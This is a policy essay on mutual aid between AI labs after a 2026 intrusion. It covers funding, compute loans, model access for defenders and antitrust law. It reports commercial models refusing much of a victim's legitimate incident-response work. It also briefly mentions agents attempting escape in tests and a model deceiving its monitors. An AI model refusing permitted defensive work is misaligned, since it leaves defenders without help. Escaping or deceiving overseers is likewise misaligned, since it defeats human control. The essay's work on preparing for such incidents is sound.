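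A small company with annual revenue of $5 million would owe about 16% of that revenue for six days of help with a problem somebody else caused. It might reasonably decide to manage alone, and the intruder could then use its servers to attack others. A third party should pay the helpers at once and collect from the responsible lab later. If nobody finds out whose model it was, the victim should still owe nothing.

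Eligibility rules can exclude small victims by accident. Officials in one state told the GAO that FEMA's cost thresholds, which depend on the state's population, are hard for sparsely populated areas to meet even after several homes have burned. An AI compact that required, say, at least $1 million of damage would similarly exclude a firm that $200,000 of damage could ruin.

In other cases the benefit is public. Suppose the borrowed engineers find a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use. The requesting lab would be paying for a repair that mostly protects others, so it might send the engineers home once its own systems were safe. A government could pay for the extra days. It could also share the cost of the whole mission, as the federal government does with fires through a grant that covers 75%. At that rate, the mission in the example would cost the government $610,866 and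 the lab $203,622. But a lab that caused the incident shouldn't receive the subsidy merely because many people were in danger.

### A fund, insurance or the government

The simplest way to pay helpers quickly is a common fund, which would pay them within 45 days and then bill the responsible lab. If six labs expect four missions like this one each year, they need about $3.3 million, or $543,000 each. California has had a similar fund for utilities since 2019. The companies and their customers finance it, and it helps pay claims when power equipment starts a wildfire.

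Equal contributions would make careful labs subsidise careless ones. The fund could charge labs more if they run riskier tests or have failed a drill, though members would have to agree on how to measure risk. The fund would also need permission to pay for help to victims who aren't members, since they may need it most.

Many cyber insurance policies cover the cost of responding to an attack, but they often require the customer to use firms that the insurer has approved. A rival lab's engineers are unlikely to be among them, so the labs would have to get the compact's responders approved in advance. Insurers also have little experience of AI incidents to base their prices on, and a flaw that affected every lab would produce all the claims at once. Insurers might charge a lot to cover that risk, or exclude it.

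A government can pay for disasters too expensive for any fund to cover, and for victims who are not members of one. But the record of federal fire payments suggests that it would often pay late. It would therefore work better for the fund to pay the helpers first and then claim the public share from the government.

All these arrangements cover the cost of help that somebody has used, but not the larger cost of keeping people ready. At the wage in the example, a reserve team of 15 working 2,000 hours a year would cost $9 million annually, nearly three times as much as the four missions. Towns pay for their fire engines all year, whether or not a neighbour borrows them. The labs could pay for a reserve through the fund at $1.5 million each, but if the team also helped hospitals and small companies, taxpayers would have good reason to cover part of the cost.

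## Lending computing power and access to models

A fire engine can arrive in time and still be useless if its hoses don't fit the local hydrants. On 7 February 1904, fire companies from Washington reached Baltimore by train a few hours after a fire started, but couldn't connect to the city's water. *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004) reports that companies also came from New York, Philadelphia and other places, and that only some of their hoses fitted. The fire burned for 30 hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings.

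The mismatch in hose couplings was partly deliberate, because manufacturers patented their own threads to keep competitors out. A researcher at the National Bureau of Standards counted about 600 sizes and variations of coupling across the country. Fire engineers had known about the problem for decades. The Bureau's *National Standard Hose Couplings* records an 1874 resolution urging every department to install standard couplings and to have adapters for helping towns whose couplings weren't standard.

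The National Fire Protection Association set a standard in 1905, but cities were slow to adopt it. By 1914, only 287 of some 8,000 cities and towns complied. Three years later, 897 cities had agreed to adopt the standard and 390 were using it. A century after the fire, 18 of the 48 largest cities, including Baltimore, had fully standard hydrants. About 40 had at least the standard hose outlet, though often not the larger outlet that feeds an engine's pump.

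Some cities changed only after a disaster of their own. In October 1991, Oakland's hydrants had three-inch outlets, while other California communities used two-and-a-half-inch ones. *The East Bay Hills Fire* (1992), from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, found that few of the state's engines carried the right adapter. Some crews that had one abandoned it with their hoses as the fire advanced, then couldn't get another at the next hydrant. The U.S. Fire Administration's *The East Bay Hills Fire* (1991) counts 440 outside engine companies, so even a small mismatch could affect a lot of equipment.

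Nonstandard hydrant fittings probably didn't decide the outcome of the Oakland fire. It ignited 790 structures in its first hour, faster than outside help could arrive, and some hydrants ran dry. Afterwards, the city replaced its hydrants with standard ones anyway.

AI companies have the same commercial reasons to keep their systems different, so a compact should plan for adapters rather than wait for uniformity. It should also keep a register of what each member has. Seck and Evans found no central record of which hydrants American cities used and had to piece one together from a manufacturer's files and letters to fire chiefs.

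### What responders would use computing for

The amount of computing a responder needs varies widely with the number of records it must review. Suppose each record of an agent's activity is 5,000 tokens long and one chip can read 2,000 tokens a second. Reading the 17,000 events at Hugging Face would take about 12 chip-hours, or an hour and a half on a server with eight chips. Reading the 9.2 million records that Anthropic had Claude review would take about 6,400 chip-hours, which is 33 days on the same server or a little over three hours on 2,000 borrowed chips. A victim studying one intrusion may therefore need only a good server, while a developer searching through everything its agents did may need a cluster.

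Responders might also run defensive AI agents to watch for the intruder's return or look for the same flaw elsewhere in the network. These agents need fewer chips, but perhaps need them for weeks.

Testing a repaired model takes more computing power. If an agent originally tried to escape in one in 1,000 test runs, the lab needs about 3,000 runs without an escape attempt before it can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. If each run occupies eight chips for five hours, the tests use 120,000 chip-hours, or 60 hours on 2,000 chips.

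Finally, borrowed machines can replace ones that responders have switched off. According to SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malicious software. With borrowed machines, a victim could restore its service and keep the original machines untouched as evidence. A lab could also keep a hospital's diagnostic tool running while it investigated its own data centre.

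| Use | Computing needed | What the lender's machines would hold or reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | A few chips for hours, or thousands | Logs, which may contain passwords and customers' data |
| Defensive agents | A few chips for weeks | Live systems |
| Testing a repaired model | Thousands of chips for days | The model's weights |
| Keeping a service running | Enough for its normal traffic | The weights and users' data |

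### What a loan involves

Differences between chips matter as much as differences between hose threads. Software written for Nvidia's chips won't run on Google's without changes, and a large model may not fit in the memory of the chips on offer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or six with 192. The closest equivalent to a hose adapter is a package that contains the program and everything it depends on, and that members have already tested on each type of chip in the register.

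The lender then has to wipe the machines and cut them off from its own network. The break-in at Hugging Face began when the company's systems processed a malicious dataset that ran the intruder's code. A lender that opened the intruder's files on an ordinary server could be attacked in the same way.

Moving the data can take longer than analysing it. Sending 500 terabytes of records over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than four and a half days. Responders could send only the records they need, or borrow machines in the data centre where the records are stored. The register should therefore list locations and connection speeds as well as chips.

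Everyone who uses the borrowed machines needs a new account, because the intruder may have stolen the old passwords. Each AI agent needs its own account too, so investigators can tell its actions from those of an engineer or the intruder. The accounts should expire when the loan ends.

Afterwards the lender must delete what the borrower left behind. The safest method is to encrypt everything from the start with a key that only the borrower controls, and then destroy the key, which makes even forgotten backups unreadable. But this doesn't prove that nobody copied the data while it was in use. Destroying the key could also destroy evidence, so the independent custodian should copy the relevant records first.

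### When the weights have to move

The last two uses in the table may require a lab to put its model's weights on somebody else's machines. Transferring 1,000 gigabytes of weights takes about 13 minutes over the same connection that needed days for the records. This speed helps the lab, but a thief could copy the weights just as quickly. Unlike a fire department that lends an engine, the lab can't be sure of getting every copy back.

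The lender's administrators, who may work for a competitor, may be able to access the weights. An attacker could also stage an incident to make the lab move its model somewhere less secure. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing the weights from the lab during an incident and a 5% chance of stealing them from a hurriedly prepared cluster. If the two risks are independent, keeping the weights at both sites raises the total chance of theft to almost 6%.

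Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and unlock it only if the machine is running approved software. This makes it harder for a curious administrator to look at a model's weights, but it protects less against a flaw in the chip or an attacker with physical access to it.

A lab can often keep a sensitive model on its own machines by sending other work to the lender. The lender can take over routine data processing, or run a model that anyone can already download, which frees the lab's trusted machines to test the sensitive model. This doesn't work if the lab has lost its main data centre or no longer trusts it. A lab that provides an essential service should therefore have a backup site that it has inspected in advance, because it is hard to judge a competitor's security during an incident.

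### The COVID-19 consortium and the reserve

The best precedent for pooling computers in an emergency is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which governments, companies and universities formed in March 2020 to give researchers access to supercomputers. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House plan for a permanent successor, reports that the consortium grew to 43 members with more than 600 petaflops of computing power, or 600 quadrillion calculations a second. The consortium reviewed over 180 proposals and supported over 100 projects, on subjects from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies.

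The consortium had a working procedure within a week, partly because it used the National Science Foundation's existing system for reviewing proposals. A week was quick for research, but the July 2026 intrusion was over in three or four days, depending on the account.

Because the members had no formal partnership agreements, they supported only work that researchers could publish. This limited how much they could help companies developing treatments. The same restriction would exclude most work on an AI incident, because that work involves stolen credentials and unreleased models. Lending the machines also delayed other research and gave staff a lot of extra work. The blueprint counts projects but doesn't estimate how many patients benefited, so it is stronger evidence that institutions can pool computers quickly than that pooling them saved lives.

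The proposed reserve would have covered other emergencies too, including cyberattacks. The proposal called for a permanent office costing $2 million a year, a shared software platform costing another $2 million, and a 20% increase in federal agencies' spending on computing capacity. An agency could use the extra machines for its own work in normal times, but in an emergency it would have to hand over a much larger share of the whole system. The office would hold at least one exercise a year, and a separate federal body would approve the rules for activating the reserve.

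Parts of the design suit scientists better than incident responders. Users would have had to submit a proposal with a plan for releasing their data and code to the public, and a company under attack could hardly publish its logs. Under the blueprint, the reserve should also handle sensitive work, so the government would have needed to make an exception to the release requirement.

The blueprint's next steps were to set up a group of agencies to work out the details, hold events about possible emergencies and contact other reserves. There is no clear public sign that a working reserve followed.

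### The refusals in July 2026

Hugging Face had enough computing power for its investigation but couldn't get the models it wanted to do the work. According to its disclosure, responders first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker, blocked the requests. The company said in a later report, quoted by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work".

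The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Running it in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems.

This account comes from Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models and so has an interest in promoting them. But other evidence is consistent with it. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models when the two companies connected their investigations, and Anthropic warns users that its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis.

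People drew different lessons from the refusals. In an earlier article in Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need models they can use "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks has a point about reading logs, since blocking that work achieves little if an attacker can download a model that does it. His argument is weaker for the most capable models, because removing their limits would also give attackers abilities that free models lack. Hugging Face wrote that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

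### Approving responders in advance

Providers have tried to solve this by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company reorganised in October 2026, has three levels of access. The lowest covers incident response and malware analysis. Applicants must prove their identity, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. At that speed, a company that applied on the Saturday of the July intrusion would have heard back on the Monday, the intrusion's last day. Approved users may still get some refusals.

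The programme isn't designed for mutual aid. Approval normally covers work on an organisation's own systems and doesn't carry over to another organisation. Security work for customers needs a separate approval, which takes about a week. An engineer on loan to a rival might therefore find that her access doesn't cover the incident. The simplest solution is for the host to get approval in advance and add helpers to its own account, if the provider's terms allow that. A compact could also ask providers to recognise its certified responders during an active incident.

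OpenAI has a similar programme, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’* reports that approved security teams can now use a product called Daybreak Blue for incident response. OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). A hospital or water company would probably qualify more easily than a model-sharing website like Hugging Face.

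The obvious risk is that an attacker will pose as a defender. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for access and ten are fronts for criminals. A careful check that catches 95% of the fronts would let through an average of 0.5, while a ten-minute check during an emergency that catches only half would let through five. This is a good reason to approve organisations in advance, even though most may never need access.

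Lending a model to even a genuine victim is risky, because the intruder in its network may have stolen the password to the account with weaker safeguards. Responders should therefore use the model only from clean machines with new accounts. The provider could let them analyse malicious code and write repairs while still blocking requests to attack other systems, and could end the access when the incident is over. It would also need records of what they did. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, which means giving up some of the privacy that Hugging Face gained by working in-house.

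Approved access can also fail when a team needs it. The provider may withdraw approval or have an outage, or a government may restrict the model. In June 2026, US restrictions on two Anthropic models drew a protest from nearly 150 security leaders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the Hugging Face incident, argues for SANS that a model counts as a fallback only if the team has already tested it. Hugging Face hadn't checked GLM-5.2 for hidden behaviour before relying on it, according to a SANS summary of the company's discussion with security leaders.

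SANS recommends that small organisations rent access to a suitable model instead of buying chips, and that they arrange this in advance because it can take weeks. A compact could do this once for all its members by keeping a tested model ready on shared machines. Victims would have to send their logs to those machines, but they could remove passwords first and would not need a provider's permission to analyse the rest.

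### A standing reserve or a right to interrupt

Responders can get a large number of chips quickly if somebody keeps them idle, or if the owner agrees to stop other work. Keeping them idle is expensive. If members want 2,000 chips for four emergencies a year, each lasting 96 hours, reserving the chips all year at $3 per chip-hour costs about $52.6 million, and responders use them only about 4% of the time.

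Interrupting other work costs less than keeping the reserve, even in a bad case. If every emergency stopped a training run on 10,000 chips for the full 96 hours, the four interruptions would cost about $11.5 million. The reserve would be cheaper only with more than 18 such emergencies a year.

However, the right to interrupt is of little use if the lender can refuse. A lab under commercial pressure might decide that its own training run was essential, and a flaw that affected every lab would give them all a good excuse to refuse. When the government was designing its reserve, Hewlett Packard Enterprise suggested that providers should not be able to opt out if their machines matched a need. Such a rule would be unreasonable for people, who may be busy with an incident of their own, but it is more practical for chips. Usage records show what each chip is doing, so an auditor can check whether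 a lender had any to spare.

The compact would have to specify the order in which lenders free up computing power. Idle chips should go first. Lenders could then reclaim the cheap capacity that cloud companies already sell on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. Training runs could follow, since they save their progress regularly and lose only the work done since the last save. Medical tools and other essential services should be exempt. Lenders would also need to put these rules in their customers' contracts, or they could owe damages for interrupting service to meet the compact's terms.

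The two approaches can be combined, much as proposed in the American blueprint. If customers fully booked the reserve's 2,000 chips for interruptible work at 20% below the normal price, the net cost would fall from $52.6 million to about $12.4 million a year. That is close to the cost of the four interruptions, and nobody would have to stop an important training run.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise also warned that an emergency could disable the computers in the reserve, which is a strong reason to keep at least a few chips separate from the members' own systems. A reserve of 64 chips would cost about $1.7 million a year at full price. At the reading speed assumed earlier, it could process Hugging Face's logs in 11 minutes and Anthropic's 9.2 million records in about four days. It would be too small to test a repaired frontier model or replace a busy service, so the compact would still need a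 right to interrupt for those jobs. Members should practise moving a real job onto each lender's chips at least once a year, because a register can list a machine as compatible even if the program won't start on it.

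## Help between competitors

Unlike neighboring fire departments, AI labs that help one another have to worry about revealing how they work to competitors and about breaking competition law. But some private companies already lend one another emergency responders, and two American arrangements come close to what labs would need.

### Refineries and power companies

Refineries and chemical plants along the Houston Ship Channel have pooled their firefighting since the 1950s through a non-profit called Channel Industries Mutual Aid. It has roughly 100 members, including oil and chemical companies, nearby cities and public fire departments. Members pay dues, train together and keep a shared list of equipment. A plant with a fire can call on its competitors for industrial pumps and firefighting foam, and it normally replaces the foam they use.

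Refineries have good reason to help a rival when its fire can close their own port. On 17 March 2019 a storage tank caught fire at the Intercontinental Terminals Company in Deer Park, and the company called in the mutual aid group. The fire spread from tank to tank and burned for three days. The company also hired a specialist contractor from Louisiana, which brought larger pumps. Chemicals later leaked into the Ship Channel, and the Coast Guard closed part of it, which delayed ships bound for other companies' terminals.

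Secrecy seems to matter little in the Houston arrangement. A foam crew sees a burning tank from the outside, and knowing its size won't help a rival refine oil more cheaply.

Secrecy matters more in the electricity industry's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group of power company executives that works with the federal government, created the program after hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in December 2015. Well over 100 electricity and gas companies belong. Each names a coordinator and signs an agreement that limits whom it may tell about another member's problems and how it may use the information. A company under attack can then ask for specialists, advice or equipment. Other members may refuse, and the company that asks normally covers the helpers' costs.

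AI labs should copy the timing of that agreement. Power companies sign it when they join, so a helper can see confidential material on the first day. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, had to negotiate their terms with OpenAI after the July break-in.

No power company seems to have published a detailed account of getting help through the programme, so it is hard to tell how well it works. Hacked companies have little reason to publicise an attack. An AI compact could require a short anonymised account of each mission. Without these accounts, members would also find it hard to learn from one another's mistakes.

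Neither arrangement fully tests what labs would have to do. Most power companies serve separate territories, so an engineer from Ohio who helps a company in Georgia learns little that could be used to take its customers. The Houston refineries do compete, but responders to a fire at one of them would see few of its trade secrets. Responders helping an AI lab may have to examine the model that its rivals most want to understand.

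### What competition law forbids

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists pooling resources among the kinds of cooperation that fear of antitrust law may deter. The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning the companies can't try to justify them.

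Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against one another on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Lending engineers to stop an intrusion doesn't raise prices or keep a product off the market, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and probably approve the loan. The terms around the loan are riskier. Engineers who spend a week at a rival's offices may learn when its next model is due, and if the two labs later release models at similar times, a plaintiff could cite that week as evidence of coordination.

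The assisting lab will also want a promise that the host won't hire the engineers it borrows. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle claims that they had conspired not to recruit one another's staff. A compact could probably still include such a promise if it covered only the people on loan and lasted only a few months. The compact should also admit any company that meets published criteria, because smaller rivals that were kept out could complain that the largest labs were denying them a service they needed.

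A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the damage. If lending help carried a one in 1,000 chance of losing a case over $100 million in damage, the expected cost would be $300,000, more than a third of the $814,488 bill for the 12 engineers and 2,000 chips in the earlier example. A lab's lawyers might reasonably advise against lending even if they thought it lawful.

### Routes under present law

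Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the strongest case that present law isn't enough. Advisers to the sponsors of the 2026 bill wrote it, so it isn't neutral, but it cites testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. According to that testimony, the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

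In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. New guidelines could list emergency help as an example of lawful cooperation.

A group of companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a plan. According to ProMarket, the most common requests involve joint ventures or sharing business information. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a problem.

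That objection is weaker for a mutual aid compact, because the labs would write it before any incident and could submit the whole text for review. The department can also choose to move faster. In 2020 it joined the FTC in promising answers within seven days on projects to deal with COVID-19. But a letter only states the department's current intentions and doesn't stop a customer, a rival or a state attorney general from suing.

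Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, lets some joint ventures limit their antitrust liability by notifying the government. Courts then judge them under the rule of reason, and they risk ordinary rather than triple damages. According to Just Security, the law is a poor fit for AI security work, which seldom involves a formal contract. A mutual aid compact would be a formal contract, but repairing a rival's servers may not count as research under the act.

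The Defense Production Act provides stronger protection. Under section 708, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for purposes that include national defence and emergency preparedness. The Attorney General has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose, and officials supervise the companies' meetings. Companies that act within the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims.

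FEMA used this power for medical supplies during the pandemic, but the agreement took effect only in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. A similar delay would be disastrous in an AI incident, but labs could have an agreement ready, as shipping companies do for carrying military cargo. They would need a willing government sponsor, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

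Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests, and these options support that view. For emergency help, a carefully drafted compact with a favourable review letter would probably be safe enough for a large lab. A small company that can't afford antitrust lawyers would benefit more from a clear statute.

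### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already passed one such statute. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were hesitating to share warnings about cyberattacks because their lawyers had told them it might violate antitrust law. The agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing. Some doubt remained, and Congress passed the statute 20 months later to settle the matter.

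Under the 2015 Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences for cybersecurity purposes. The same clause covers "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat. A bank can therefore give a rival a list of the addresses an attacker is using and send an engineer to help block them. The Act does not permit price-fixing or dividing up a market.

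Many AI incidents would fall under this clause. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they posed a cyber threat like any other intruder, so a rival company could have lent engineers under the Act's protection. Theft of a model's weights through a hacked server should qualify too.

The Act is less helpful when nobody has broken into anything. If a lab finds that its model can deceive its monitors, a rival's specialists might be the best people to investigate, but the problem may not count as a cyber threat. The Act may not cover distillation either, because it excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and a company that distils a model may do no more than open accounts and ask questions.

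The protection also keeps expiring. The Act lapsed on 1 October 2025, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the president signed another extension on 3 February, which ran to 30 September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date. A stopgap budget then moved the deadline again, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December.

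Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The obstacle is that Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, which is largely unrelated to cybersecurity (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

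Retroactive renewal protects companies that kept sharing during a lapse, but they couldn't have known at the time that Congress would renew the law that way. A compact shouldn't depend on a law that might expire during a mission. It could at least provide that helpers finish urgent work under ordinary law if the Act lapses, and lawyers could check those terms in advance.

### The bill of July 2026

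Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House the same day. The summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a response to distillation by Chinese labs. The summary cites roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that the labs used to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Google is among the bill's supporters.

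The text goes well beyond distillation. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), two or more companies could exchange information or assistance to deal with six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in ways that threaten national security
- AI that substantially helps somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
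- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that escapes or weakens the control of the people responsible for it
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weaknesses that let outsiders gain access to AI, if this creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

"Assistance" includes software, hardware, data, personnel and other resources. That covers nearly everything members of a mutual aid compact would lend, from an investigator to a cluster of chips. Latta's earlier version, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have added to the annual defence bill in June, has the same definition but differs in other parts.

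| | Amendment, 18 June | Bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Software, hardware, data, personnel and other resources | The same |
| Joint delays | Protects exchanges of information or help to coordinate a delay | Protects the agreement to delay |
| Who must get notice of a delay | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| Who can seek an injunction | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
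| What defeats the protection | Either agency determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition | The companies fail to prove their defence; for injunctions, it is also enough to show that their actions would probably increase AI risks overall |

The senators' own defence bill amendment of 13 July, an intermediate step printed alongside the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), had dropped notice to the FTC but still protected only exchanges about a delay.

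The last row of the table matters most to a company's lawyers. Under the June version, an official who changed their mind about a project could have removed its protection, whereas under the July version a court would decide. This gives companies more certainty, but it removes the FTC's role and makes it harder for the government to stop a project that turns out to harm competition.

### What a lab would have to prove

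The bill gives companies an affirmative defence. A lab could still be sued, and to be protected it would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for a covered security purpose. An action still counts as exclusively for that purpose if an insubstantial part of it has another purpose. A lab that receives help must also use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

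Good records would make the defence much easier. The host lab can show why a rival's engineers came if they arrive with a written task list and leave with no files. But it may lose protection for the whole visit if they also spend an afternoon discussing product plans.

The bill doesn't protect "exchanges of price or cost information", so labs could have trouble arranging payment for aid. Standard rates would avoid itemised invoices, but rivals meeting to set an hourly price for chips would look a lot like price-fixing. An independent body should therefore set the rates and collect the money without showing any lab another's costs.

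The bill excludes boycotts too. Suppose six labs learn that one customer is using their models to plan cyberattacks. The bill would let them share what they had found, but they would be safer deciding separately whether to close the account than agreeing to close it together.

Coverage could be uncertain at the start of an incident. Theft by a criminal gang is covered only if it creates a substantial risk of one of the listed dangers, and responders may not know who the thief is. Lending chips to keep a hospital's diagnostic tool running also has a less clear security purpose than investigating why the tool failed. Congress could fix both problems by protecting help that a company reasonably believed was necessary to respond to a covered risk, even if the belief proved wrong.

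The bill would not require companies to notify the government before giving emergency help. It would require advance notice only when companies agree to delay or limit AI development or use, although the sponsors' summary mentions notice before "any coordinated action". Companies making such an agreement would have to send the notice before they start, but would not have to wait for approval.

The bill also relies on the 2015 Act for its definitions of antitrust law and of the organisations it covers. If that Act expired, courts would probably still apply the definitions as Congress wrote them, but copying them into the bill would remove the doubt.

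The bill has made little visible progress. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). The bill tracker FastDemocracy showed no further action in August (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but it seems to have run into trouble in negotiations. Neither chamber is known to have passed the separate bill by early December.

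### The case against an exemption

Critics suspect that the largest labs want an antitrust exemption to protect their lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The Trump administration calls it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

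It is reasonable to worry that cooperation between AI labs could limit competition. If the leading labs agreed to hold back their next models, each could keep selling its current one without fear that a rival would overtake it. They could also set safety conditions that they already met but a new company couldn't afford to meet. ProMarket warns that even a coalition formed to defend against cyberattacks could become a front for a cartel.

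Others think an exemption is unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors who coordinate a slower rollout for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another worried that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can revise guidance more easily.

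The Chamber doesn't say how many experts answered, and its question was about slowing down AI. Someone who opposes an exemption for a slowdown could easily accept one for lending an engineer during a break-in. The companies' request was also about a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360. Much of the opposition to an exemption therefore has little to do with mutual aid.

Emergency help could weaken the incumbents' advantage. A small company that can call on the best security engineers in the industry has less need to sell itself to a larger one for protection. But the compact would have this effect only if it were open to small companies and to victims that don't build AI. The critics would have a point if it helped only the six largest labs.

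### Emergency help and joint slowdowns

A joint slowdown is legally much riskier than lending staff because it limits output. Felstead distinguishes several versions. If each lab decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement for antitrust law to forbid. If the labs sign a contract to pause together, a court might find it illegal per se. The arrangement is easier to defend if each lab makes a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs tests and triggers the pauses, but one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work.

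For a pause to be credible, labs need to promise to stop, check that the others have stopped and punish anyone who cheats. These steps also make a pause legally dangerous, because a prosecutor would look for them in a cartel. Lending help needs none of them, since a lab can send three engineers to another lab whether or not anyone else releases a product.

The bill deals with help and joint delays in separate paragraphs, so Congress could pass the one on help and leave the one on delays for later. This would sacrifice some cooperation on slowdowns, which Felstead thinks may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry. But holding back the fairly uncontroversial provision on help until Congress settles the very controversial one on delays would also do harm, especially if another serious incident came first.

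Helping each other with safety is hard to separate from agreeing to limit products when a flaw affects every lab. Suppose six labs learn that an attacker can take over their agents through the same feature. The safest response is for all of them to switch it off for two days while engineers test a repair. An agreement to do so would be a joint limit on their products, which carries legal risk. They can avoid most of that risk by sharing the warning and letting each lab decide alone. Few labs would keep a dangerous feature running to win two days of extra sales, but leaving the decision to each lab would probably fail for a six-month pause.

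Borrowed computing raises a similar difficulty. A compact that obliges labs to interrupt training runs and lend the chips also delays their next models. The delay is a side effect and lasts only a few days, but rivals would have agreed to it in advance. The labs should describe this rule openly in any request for a review letter, and the compact should cap how long a run can stop. The cap would help show that labs were stopping runs to free chips and weren't using emergencies to slow down a competitor.

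### Protecting trade secrets

Even if a lab were fully immune from antitrust liability, it might refuse help because it doesn't want a rival to see how its models work. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lab that let competitors see its systems without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection.

The assisting lab also takes a risk, because the host may accuse it of theft if it releases a similar feature a year later. Waymo, the self-driving car company, sued Uber over thousands of files that an engineer had allegedly taken when leaving Waymo, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. An assisting lab is much better protected if it can prove that its engineers never saw a secret than if it can only promise that they forgot it.

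A non-disclosure agreement should therefore specify who may see the host's information and what they may use it for. Many commercial agreements include a clause that lets people use whatever they remember afterwards. An AI compact should leave that clause out, because an experienced researcher can remember the main idea behind a training method without copying a file. The agreement should also bar each side from training models on the other's records, and require responders to delete any copies that their AI tools keep.

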